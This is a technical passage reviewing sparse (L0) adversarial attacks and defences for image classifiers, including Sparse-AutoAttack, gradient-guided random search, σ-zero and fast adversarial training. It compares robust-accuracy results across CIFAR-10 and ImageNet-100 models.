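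The scores can still reach a point where further updates don't change the selection. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the model's answer is still correct, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones but keeps the colour changes.

An experiment on the L1-trained Fast-EG-L1 model measured how much each part of the attack contributes at 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the change into colours and a mask weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and restarts that randomly replace the scores lowered it further to 18.1%. Varying either step size by a factor of 16 made little difference, keeping robust accuracy between 18.1% and 21.0%.

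### The ensemble

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD first, then the projected version, and finally Sparse-RS. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations per image and works only on images that the earlier attacks failed to break. Zhong and Liu ordered the attacks by speed and success rate.

They left out the original AutoAttack's automatic step sizes, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and DLR loss because these did not improve the attack under L0 limits. They give no figures for this, but it is plausible for the step sizes and momentum, which help a search that climbs steadily towards a maximum. Sparse-PGD instead jumps whenever the mask changes and restarts whenever the mask stops changing. They also dropped targeted attacks, because a single long run that accepted any wrong answer worked better than dividing the same number of gradient computations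 among several target classes.

Without the DLR loss, the ensemble may overestimate the robustness of a model with very large scores, because such scores can stall an attack that uses cross-entropy. Sparse-RS would normally work against such a model because Croce and colleagues designed it to minimise the margin. But Zhong and Liu run it with cross-entropy too, so the model could stall all three attacks. An evaluator can guard against this by running Sparse-RS again with the margin.

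The published description of Sparse-PGD also differs slightly from the code. Zhong and Liu state that the attack uses cross-entropy, but according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the official evaluation script uses a loss that switches from cross-entropy to the margin once the margin falls below 0.5. Anyone who reimplements the attack from the description may therefore get slightly different results.

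The ensemble is slow, taking 148 minutes to test 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on one V100 graphics card. Run separately, the two versions of Sparse-PGD took 42 and 45 minutes and Sparse-RS took 59, for almost the same total. Running the attacks in sequence saved little time because the test used sTRADES, a model trained with Sparse-PGD, and most images survived the first two attacks. More vulnerable models leave fewer images for the later attacks.

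Newer hardware also shortens the run. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports about 9 to 12 minutes per 1,000 images on an L40 card for three other models, even with every attack running on all images. If a gradient computation counts as two forward passes, an image that no attack breaks requires 70,000 forward passes.

The official code accompanies *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024), the conference paper that introduced the ensemble. It includes an option to run the three attacks separately on all images and then combine the results. This is slower than running the attacks in sequence, but it gives evaluators the separate figures they need to compare Sparse-RS with the gradient attacks.

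### The fall at 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu trained two PreActResNet-18 classifiers on PGD₀ with the hyperparameters from 2019, one with ordinary adversarial training and the other with TRADES, which trains the model to classify unaltered images correctly and penalises it if its output changes under attack. The table gives the robust accuracies of these two models and five other CIFAR-10 models at 20 pixels. The CornerSearch figures cover 1,000 images, and all the others cover the full test set.

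| Model | Unaltered images | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀-trained | 77.5% | 62.8% | 56.0% | 16.5% | 2.9% | 9.9% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀-trained, TRADES | 90.0% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 24.1% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
| Undefended | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
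| L∞-trained, generated data | 87.4% | 52.6% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 6.1% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| L2-trained, strong augmentation | 91.8% | 64.2% | 25.5% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| L1-trained, L1-APGD | 80.7% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| L1-trained, Fast-EG-L1 | 76.2% | 60.8% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 24.6% | 18.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |

An evaluator who relied on PGD₀ would have ranked the two PGD₀-trained models as the most robust in the table. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, they were the least robust except for the undefended model. The L∞-trained model withstood 20-pixel changes on more images than either of them, even though its training included no sparse attacks.

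PGD₀ didn't fail for lack of computing time. Zhong and Liu ran it for 300 steps from five starting points, once without a target and once for each of the nine wrong classes. This took 750 minutes per 1,000 images, about five times as long as the full Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble.

Tested with SparseFool alone, the TRADES model would have a robust accuracy of 85.1%, less than five points below its accuracy on unaltered images. SparseFool has no limit on the number of pixels it changes, so Zhong and Liu had to let it finish and then restore all but 20 of the changed pixels. This often undid the attack's success, which partly explains the high accuracy. A high robust accuracy under SparseFool at a fixed pixel limit is therefore very weak evidence that a model is robust.

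On both PGD₀-trained models, Sparse-RS did much better than every gradient attack, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. The gap was especially large on the TRADES model, where robust accuracy was 4.9% under Sparse-RS and 27.3% under the better version of Sparse-PGD. Gradient masking can still affect Sparse-PGD, though it is less prone to the problem than PGD₀. The results are also consistent with catastrophic overfitting.

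Models that Zhong and Liu trained and tested at other limits behaved similarly. At 10 pixels, the ordinary PGD₀-trained model's robust accuracy fell from 66.1% under PGD₀ to 15.1% under Sparse-AutoAttack, and the TRADES version's fell from 72.1% to 13.9%. On CIFAR-100, also at 10 pixels, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 29.9% to 6.5% and the TRADES version's from 46.3% to 10.2%.

None of these figures comes from directly re-testing the 2019 model. That model was a smaller network without a ResNet's shortcut connections, and its reported figure was for 10 pixels. With the same pixel limit, CornerSearch left it at 46.0% but left the new ordinary model at 20.7%. The newer test drew three times as many combinations, which may account for part of this gap, but the original model may also have been more robust than its successors. The results show that PGD₀ is not a reliable test and that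 its training recipe can fail badly, but they do not show how far the original 46.0% would have fallen.

### Models trained under other limits

Of the models not trained on L0 attacks, the two L1-trained models were the most robust, with about 17% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. This makes sense because L1 attacks often concentrate their changes on a few pixels. However, a 20-pixel change can far exceed the usual L1 limit of 12, so the test allows much larger changes than these models were trained to resist. For the model trained on L1-APGD, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 45.9% at 10 pixels to 29.0% at 15 and 16.9% at 20.

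The advantage of L1 training is small at 10 pixels. Two of the L2-trained models reached 43.1% and 43.8% there, and both classified over 90% of unaltered images correctly. At 20 pixels they fell to 10.2% and 14.1%. The other two of Zhong and Liu's four L2-trained models had 4.9% and 7.2%, and their four L∞-trained models had between 5.3% and 6.7%.

For comparison, sTRADES, the best model they trained on Sparse-PGD, kept 61.7% accuracy when attacks could change 20 pixels. This figure depends almost entirely on Sparse-RS, because the other two attacks rely on the model's gradients, which are misleading.

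Counting coordinates instead of pixels would make the same models look far more robust. When Croce and colleagues tested an L1-trained model with Sparse-RS, its robust accuracy was 19.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels and 61.7% when it could change 24 coordinates. For an L2-trained model, the figures were 14.3% and 36.6%.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* independently replicated the results for L∞- and L2-trained models, using the official code to test the same eight models on 1,000 or 2,000 images each. Every robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was within about 1.2 points of the earlier figure. The models' robust accuracy was 15% to 30% under PGD₀ and 4.7% to 13.7% under the ensemble. The test did not include any PGD₀-trained models, so the evidence on those comes only from Zhong and Liu.

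Sparse-RS was the strongest single attack on the L∞-trained models, and Sparse-PGD was the strongest on those trained for L1 and L2. Zhong and Liu attribute the misleading gradients to the non-convex L0 limit, since selecting k pixels can take the search far from the direction of the gradient. But the limit is the same for every model, so training must also affect how well a gradient predicts the result of a large change to one pixel.

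### Larger images and the query limit

Gradients were more useful on larger images. Zhong and Liu trained ResNet-34 classifiers on ImageNet-100 and on GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs. They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels and tested 500 from each dataset. Attacks could change up to 200 pixels (0.4% of the image) on ImageNet-100 and 600 pixels (1.2%) on GTSRB.

| Dataset and model | Unaltered images | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-AutoAttack |
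|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, undefended | 83.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100, PGD₀-trained | 76.0% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 18.8% | 1.8% |
| Traffic signs, undefended | 99.9% | 18.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, PGD₀-trained | 99.8% | 37.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on PGD₀ again gave almost no protection. On traffic signs, it raised accuracy under Sparse-RS from 18.0% to 37.6%, but both versions of Sparse-PGD fooled the PGD₀-trained classifier on every image it had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS had lowered the accuracy of the PGD₀-trained models more than Sparse-PGD did, so neither type of attack would have been enough on its own for both datasets.

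The size of the search probably limits Sparse-RS. With 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, its schedule proposes about 15,400 pixel changes over 10,000 queries, or roughly 15 for each pixel. With 200 pixels on ImageNet-100, it proposes about 149,000, or only about three for each of the 50,176 pixels, each of which has eight possible colours. The attack also tests many of these changes in large groups, so it may reject a useful change because others in its group were harmful.

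Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS's results were still improving at 10,000 queries, but they kept that limit because a longer search would have taken too much computation. An evaluator with more time would have to start again with a higher limit, because the schedule scales with the total number of queries and a finished run can't be continued under the same one. A longer search could lower robust accuracy further on models where Sparse-RS is the strongest attack. This hardly matters for the PGD₀-trained CIFAR-10 models, whose robust accuracy is already below 5%, but it makes the higher figures for models trained on Sparse-PGD less certain.

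## Gradient masking in models trained against Sparse-PGD

After breaking the classifiers trained on PGD₀, Zhong and Liu trained two replacements, sAT and sTRADES, on Sparse-PGD. These were the most robust models in their study, with 36.2% and 61.7% robust accuracy, respectively, when attacks could change 20 pixels. Those figures come almost entirely from Sparse-RS, because the gradient attacks barely worked on either model.

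### How Zhong and Liu trained the models

sAT uses ordinary adversarial training, and sTRADES uses TRADES. In both cases, every update runs 20 steps of Sparse-PGD, compared with 10,000 in an evaluation. Sparse-RS can't do this job because it is too weak with only 20 queries, and training on it gave almost no robustness.

Zhong and Liu adapted Sparse-PGD to these short runs, and measured the effect of each choice on sTRADES with Sparse-AutoAttack:

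- For each batch of images, they picked the projected or the unprojected version of the attack at random. This gave 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.5% for always using the projected version and 39.4% for always using the unprojected one.
- They let the training attack change 120 pixels, six times the limit in the test. Training at 20 pixels gave 34.0%, and training at 200 gave 55.5%.
- The attack replaced its pixel scores with random ones only after the selected pixels had stayed the same for ten steps. With the usual three steps, robust accuracy was 51.7%.

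The first result resembles the one with SLIDE under L1 limits, where a model trained on one narrow kind of change had little resistance to other kinds. Mixing the two versions probably helps by making the training examples more varied.

### White-box and black-box results at 20 pixels

| Attack, up to 20 pixels | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | 81.2% | 88.3% |
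| PGD₀ | 78.0% | 86.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.9% | 84.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.3% | 81.7% |
| CornerSearch | 52.1% | 69.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 36.2% | 61.7% |

An evaluator using only white-box attacks would have measured robust accuracy of about 75% for sAT, more than twice the ensemble's figure, and about 82% for sTRADES. The gap between the two models would have been six points instead of 25. Both black-box attacks succeeded more often than every gradient attack, which suggests gradient masking.

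The pattern was the same for models trained and tested at 10 pixels, but the gaps were smaller. Under the better version of Sparse-PGD, sAT had 77.6% accuracy and sTRADES had 84.5%, compared with 57.4% and 71.6% under Sparse-RS. On traffic signs at 600 pixels, the gap nearly disappeared, with 88.6% accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD and 88.4% under Sparse-RS. Training on Sparse-PGD therefore doesn't always make its gradients useless.

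### Why the gradient misleads

According to Zhong and Liu, the gradient may be accurate, but the attack can't follow it because each step ends with a projection onto the non-convex L0 set.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* provides a way to check this, because it examines changes to one pixel at a time, with no projection involved. Its bound of 3λ/2 on the error of the gradient's prediction for a full pixel change comes from a more general one. If v is the change to a pixel's colour and g is the gradient of the margin at that pixel, then

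| true change in margin − g · v | ≤ λ‖v‖₂² / 2 ≤ 3λ/2

where λ again measures how fast the gradient changes. The gradient can drift by at most λ times the distance travelled, and adding up this drift over the whole move gives the middle expression. Each of the three colour channels can move by at most 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most 3.

Changing a pixel is therefore guaranteed to lower the margin only if the gradient predicts a reduction of more than 3λ/2. One pixel is guaranteed to be better than another only if their predictions differ by more than the sum of their error bounds. The paper measures how good the predictions are but doesn't estimate λ for real networks.

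To do this, the paper ran a search on images set aside for the purpose, stopped it partway, and tried each possible single-pixel addition and removal. It then compared each change's actual effect on the margin with the effect the gradient predicted. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means changes predicted to help more tend to help less. Rank correlation compares only the order of the pixels. The last column covers nine CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ or L2 attacks.

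| Measurement before step 1,000 | sAT | sTRADES | Nine other robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for adding a pixel | −0.29 | −0.13 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Rank correlation for adding a pixel | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| Rank correlation for removing a pixel | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Gradient picks the best of eight extreme colours | 13% | 11% | 26% to 36% |

Picking a colour at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so on sAT and sTRADES the gradient is no better than chance for choosing a colour. Using it to choose which pixels to change works slightly worse than choosing them at random. Since these are single-pixel changes, projection can't be the whole explanation. Training is probably another cause, because Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to pick pixels and so trains the models most heavily to withstand changes to the pixels that the gradient ranks highest.

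A gradient attack can succeed despite a negative correlation. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the correlation for adding a pixel was −0.09, yet projected Sparse-PGD reduced robust accuracy to 0.2% at 10 pixels. Adversarial examples are so common around an undefended model's images that an attack can often find one even when the gradient is a poor guide.

### Keeping only improvements

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats every L0 attack as a search that combines a method for proposing a new set of changed pixels with a rule for accepting or rejecting it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, even when the loss gets worse, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only those that improve the loss.

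A simplified example shows how much the acceptance rule matters when the gradient is uninformative. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels and the attacker may change 20. Changing any of 50 helpful pixels lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once it has changed 10 of them.

An attacker who accepts every proposal has to find all ten helpful pixels at once. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 changed pixels, and the chance that any particular ten are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)^10. Multiplying the two gives at most about a one in 70 million chance of success per step.

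Now suppose the attacker swaps one pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if it lowers the margin. With no helpful pixels yet, a random swap adds one with probability 50/1,004, so the first takes about 20 attempts. With nine already found, a swap must replace one of the 11 unhelpful pixels with one of the 41 remaining helpful ones. This has probability 11/20 × 41/1,004, so the last pixel takes about 45 attempts. Finding all ten takes about 300 attempts on average.

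Real pixels differ in how much they help the attack, and on most models Sparse-PGD gets some information about which pixels help. But the assumption that pixels' effects add up is fairly realistic. At the states tested, the effect of swapping one pixel for another had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

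The attack they built on this idea, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), lets the gradient influence the proposals but not the decision to accept them. It follows five rules:

1. Accept a proposal only if it lowers the margin.
2. Choose the pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for those the gradient favours.
3. Follow the gradient more closely when choosing which changed pixels to restore.
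4. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours, and don't adjust it afterwards.
5. Don't propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a proposal.

For the second and third rules, GRS draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's predicted benefit, measured in standard deviations from the average, and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the predictions affect the draw. For additions, T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, T is 1, and such a pixel is 55 times as likely.

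The two temperatures differ mainly because of measurements on ImageNet. On two robust models, the gradient predicted that adding the 0.1% of pixels it ranked highest would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 per pixel, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. Predictions were much better for removals, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on the four robust models, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

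The fourth rule needs only the sign of the gradient in each colour channel, which is less demanding than ranking thousands of pixels. The fifth rule is necessary because the attack would otherwise keep selecting the same few pixels, since the gradient stays the same until the image changes.

With a limit of k pixels, the complete attack runs as follows:

1. Give k random pixels random colours, then compute the margin and the gradient.
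2. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to restore, leaving out any on the list of recent proposals. The number shrinks over time on the same schedule as in Sparse-RS.
3. Add the drawn pixels to the list. If too few pixels remain available for a later draw, clear it.
4. Build the new image and compute its margin and gradient.
5. If the margin fell, keep the new image and clear the list. Otherwise, return to the previous image and its gradient.
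6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the model is wrong or the steps run out.

Each GRS step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a step of Sparse-PGD. Running 10,000 steps takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, less than half of the ensemble's maximum. On CIFAR-10, GRS took under three minutes per 1,000 images, about a quarter of the time the ensemble's three attacks took when run in full.

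### Results on 18 settings

The main comparison covers 13 combinations of model and pixel limit on CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models at 50 pixels. GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight of these 18 cases, not significantly different in nine and significantly weaker in one. The table shows a selection of the cases. In its last column, an image counts as broken if either attack broke it.

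| Model and limit | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT, 20 pixels | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES, 20 pixels | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| L∞-trained ResNet-18, 20 pixels | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| L2-trained WideResNet, 20 pixels | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| L2-trained ResNet-18, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
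| ImageNet transformer, L∞-trained, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, undefended, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

GRS's one clear loss in the main comparison was on the L2-trained ResNet-18, where unprojected Sparse-PGD alone also beat it. The gradient is unusually informative on that model, which probably suits an attack that relies entirely on it. GRS also lost on the undefended ResNet-50 when the limit rose to 100 pixels, by 0.9% to 0.3%.

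Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. GRS is therefore a good replacement for the ensemble when time is short, but running both is useful if there is enough time.

The acceptance rule had by far the largest effect on GRS. When GRS accepted every proposal, robust accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, higher than under Sparse-PGD. The proposals worked the same way in both runs, so this is strong evidence that gradient attacks fail on this model because they accept bad moves. Removing the list of recent proposals raised robust accuracy from 58.0% to 62.0%.

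It is less clear why GRS beats Sparse-RS on sTRADES, since the gradient's predictions there are worse than chance. In tests on an earlier version of GRS, which also left robust accuracy at 58.0%, choosing pixels without the gradient raised robust accuracy to 59.1%, and choosing colours without the gradient raised it to 60.3%. The paper does not explain why the gradient helped. The averages, each taken over only 64 images, may hide some images on which the gradient's predictions are useful. GRS's lead over the ensemble on sTRADES came from a net gain of 67 images out of 2,000.

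### How much overestimation remains

The pooled figures show that Sparse-AutoAttack overstated the robustness of sTRADES by at least five points and that of sAT by at least three. On sAT, GRS and the ensemble left almost the same robust accuracy, 34.8% and 35.2%, but GRS broke 66 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 58 that GRS missed. Both attacks therefore missed too many adversarial examples for either figure to be close to the true robust accuracy.

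More computation lowers robust accuracy further. The earlier version of GRS, run for 23,000 steps, reduced it to 55.3% on sTRADES and 32.1% on sAT, using about as much computation as the full ensemble. On sTRADES, this single run gave a lower accuracy than the pooled result of GRS and the ensemble at 10,000 steps.

A much larger gap appears in Zhong and Liu's tests of patch attacks, which change square blocks of pixels. Two 3 by 3 blocks cover at most 18 pixels, which may take any colour, so every such attack also satisfies a 20-pixel L0 limit. The patch version of Sparse-AutoAttack reduced an sTRADES model's accuracy to 46.7%. This model has the same accuracy on unaltered images, 89.8%, as the one in the main test, so they are very probably the same model. If so, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, 15 points below the published figure and almost 10 points below the pooled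 one.

The difference is even larger on ImageNet-100. sAT had a robust accuracy of 61.2% against the ordinary ensemble with a limit of 200 pixels. A patch attack with two blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, which also changes at most 200 pixels, reduced this to 10.0%. A successful patch attack within the pixel limit is a valid L0 attack, so the ensemble missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images. Zhong and Liu treat patches as a separate kind of attack and don't use these results to correct the L0 figures.

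Training on scattered pixel changes may have taught the models to ignore isolated changes, leaving them vulnerable to solid blocks of changed pixels. Attacks that choose pixels individually would rarely form such a block by chance.

The patch results also complicate the account of gradient masking. On sTRADES, with two 3-by-3 blocks, the projected version of Sparse-PGD left robust accuracy at 46.9%, while the patch version of Sparse-RS left it at 65.5%, so the gradient attack was much stronger. This may be partly because the patch version of Sparse-PGD changes colours in steps of 0.0125, while the ordinary version uses steps of 0.25. With a single 5-by-5 block, increasing the step size from 0.0125 to 0.25 raised robust accuracy from 26.7% to 58.1%.

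This fits the bound on the gradient's error, which is smaller over shorter distances. Small steps might therefore help on scattered pixels too. Zhong and Liu chose the ordinary step size using an L1-trained model, and did not report testing smaller steps on sTRADES. The evidence in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* that adjusting colours doesn't help GRS also comes from steps of 0.25.

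### Training with a one-step attack

Training with 20 attack steps per update took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and over 300 on ImageNet-100. To shorten this, Zhong and colleagues tried a single step of Sparse-PGD, but the resulting sAT models showed catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their accuracy when attacks could change 20 pixels.

| Pixels changed in training | Unaltered images | One-step Sparse-PGD | Sparse-AutoAttack |
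|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 | 70.2% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

All three models were more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which is a warning sign that is easy to spot. The L∞ model that Gomes tested was also more accurate under the one-step attack used to train it. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the pixels it changes may reveal that label, and the model may have learned to use them to classify the image.

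Under L∞ and L2 limits, this kind of overfitting typically happens because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true here by shrinking the one-step changes. The model trained at 20 pixels had 69.1% accuracy with changes at a fifth of full size and 80.4% at two fifths, so smaller changes did not expose the weakness.

The problem was the attack's choice of pixels. On models trained with 20 steps, the pixels that one-step Sparse-PGD chose had almost no overlap with those that Sparse-AutoAttack chose. Allowing more pixels in training increased the overlap but made training unstable, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 32.5% at 120 pixels. Zhong and colleagues also tried eight methods designed to prevent overfitting under other perturbation limits. NuAT reached 51.9% robust accuracy, and none of the others exceeded 15%.

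They also found that the training loss is unusually rough under L0 limits. A tiny change to the model's weights can make a different set of pixels the most harmful, so the gradient used to update the weights can jump. They proved a bound on the size of this jump, which grows with the distance between the most harmful image changes before and after the weight change. At the limits used in training, that distance, summed over all coordinates, can reach 720 under L0, compared with about 193 under L∞.

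Measurements support this. Even when only one pixel was changed, the weight gradients from a one-step attack and a 10,000-step attack were 15.8 apart on average, while the distances under the other limits were below 0.001. These measurements come from different models, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is very large. Taking more attack steps doesn't remove the roughness. The 20-step version of sAT also suffered catastrophic overfitting unless each attack stopped as soon as the model misclassified the input.

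### Smoothing the loss

The remedy, called Fast-LS-L0, adds two techniques to one-step sTRADES. The first, self-adaptive training, starts halfway through training and gradually replaces each image's fixed label with a running average of the model's own predictions. If the model has been classifying a picture of a cat as 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", the label moves towards that mixture. Such soft labels reduce how sharply the loss can change with the weights. Before the attack begins, the second technique adds random noise to up to twice as many pixels as the attack changes.

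TRADES itself contributes to the smoothing. It uses the model's prediction on the unaltered image as a soft label for the attacked image, and balances the loss on unaltered images against a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack.

One-step sTRADES alone reached 31.0% robust accuracy at 20 pixels. Self-adaptive training raised this to 61.4%, and the noise raised it to 63.0%. With one-step sAT, self-adaptive training alone gave 29.3%, while mixing the losses on unaltered and attacked images gave 2.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), Zhong, Huang and Liu concluded from these results that soft labels do more to prevent overfitting than mixing the losses does.

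### The best L0 figures so far

The same two additions also improved training with 20 attack steps. The table covers CIFAR-10 models of the same size at 20 pixels.

| Model | Training time | Unaltered images | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 5.3 hours | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sAT with both additions | 5.5 hours | 80.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
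| sTRADES | 5.5 hours | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with both additions | 5.4 hours | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-L0 | 0.8 hours | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

The additions lowered sTRADES's accuracy on unaltered images by more than seven points and raised its accuracy under attack by less than four, but they also made its gradients less misleading. The gap between the better version of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS shrank from 20 points to six, and on Fast-LS-L0 it was less than two. On ImageNet-100, at 200 pixels, Sparse-PGD did slightly better than Sparse-RS on Fast-LS-L0. With less masking, the gradient attacks provide a more independent check on the random search.

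Zhong and colleagues report their highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 78.6%, for a ConvNeXt-T network trained with Fast-LS-L0. They don't give separate figures for each attack on this model, so readers can't check it for signs of masking. A Swin-T transformer trained the same way reached only 58.9%. On ImageNet-100, the best result was 77.8%, from 20-step sTRADES with both additions. Fast-LS-L0 reached 72.4% there in about an eighth of the training time.

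All of these figures come from attacks that choose pixels individually. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GRS on the original sAT and sTRADES but not on the improved models, and Zhong and colleagues report no patch attacks on the improved models. Testing patches matters most on ImageNet-100, where two patches within the same pixel limit reduced the original sAT from 61.2% to 10.0%.

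## Disagreement over which L0 attack is strongest

Besides Sparse-AutoAttack and GRS, another candidate for a standard L0 test is the white-box attack that Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025) describe in *σ-zero*. They say it outperforms all competing sparse attacks, including Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it on nine robust CIFAR-10 models and found it far weaker than Sparse-AutoAttack on all of them. Much of this disagreement arises because the two papers count changes differently.

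### How σ-zero works

σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack like EAD, but it minimises the number of changed coordinates. It solves

minimise L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1

where δ is the change to the image x, and d is the number of coordinates. While the model's answer is correct, L is the margin plus 1. Once the answer is wrong, L is zero.

The sum is a smooth approximation of the L0 count. The true count adds 1 for every changed coordinate, however small the change, so its gradient can't guide an attack. With the default σ of 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the approximation, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The slope is steep for small changes and nearly flat for large ones, so gradient descent pushes small changes back to zero and mostly leaves large ones alone.

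Dividing by d keeps the second term below 1. An image that fools the model therefore always scores better than one that doesn't, and σ-zero, unlike EAD, doesn't have to search for a weight between the two terms.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute value.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the result to the box. The step size starts at 1 and gradually falls towards zero.
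3. Restore every coordinate whose change is smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the image now fools the model, raise τ by 1% of the step size to make the next changes sparser. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.

At the end, the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changed coordinates.

The threshold is essential. When Cinà and colleagues removed it in a test on one CIFAR-10 model, the median number of coordinates the attack changed rose from 32 to more than 3,000, out of 3,072. Adapting the threshold matters much less. With a fixed threshold, the median was still 32, and the success rate at 50 coordinates fell only from 73.0% to 71.7%.

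### The claim and its evidence

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For the minimum-norm attacks, they measured the median number of coordinates each had to change to fool the model. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained CIFAR-10 model, the median was 32 for σ-zero, 34 for B&B started from a misclassified image, and 52 for FMN. On an L∞-trained ImageNet transformer, the medians were 23, 31 and 58, in the same order. B&B took 178 seconds per image on the transformer, while σ-zero took less than six.

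Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks that work within a fixed limit, stopping σ-zero as soon as it found an adversarial example within that limit. The gradient attacks had 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries. They say σ-zero did best in 17 of 18 configurations, with the Fast-EG-L1 model as the exception.

The detailed results are slightly less favorable to σ-zero. On two MNIST and four CIFAR-10 models, each tested at three limits on the number of changed coordinates, it was best or tied for best in 14 of 18 cases. Its lead was clearer on ImageNet, where it beat the next best attack by 4 to 13 percentage points on four models with a limit of 100 coordinates.

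The 2024 version of *σ-zero* included no L0-trained models. The 2025 version adds two by Zhong and colleagues, labeled C11 and C12, in an appendix. C11 is almost certainly sTRADES and C12 sAT, because C11 classifies at least 87.6% of unaltered images correctly and sAT only 84.5%. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from the reported success rates.

| Attack | sTRADES, 24 coordinates | sTRADES, 50 coordinates | sAT, 24 coordinates | sAT, 50 coordinates |
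|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, default settings | 87.6% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 86.4% | 82.9% | 75.5% | 65.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 84.1% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 73.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 71.9% | 58.1% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| FMN | 60.4% | 25.3% | 51.7% | 21.8% |
| σ-zero, adjusted settings | 55.2% | 15.0% | 45.4% | 9.9% |

With its default settings, σ-zero was the weakest attack in the table. Cinà and colleagues then raised σ from 0.001 to 1 and lowered the initial threshold to 0.1, which made it the strongest. This undercuts their claim that the attack needs no careful tuning.

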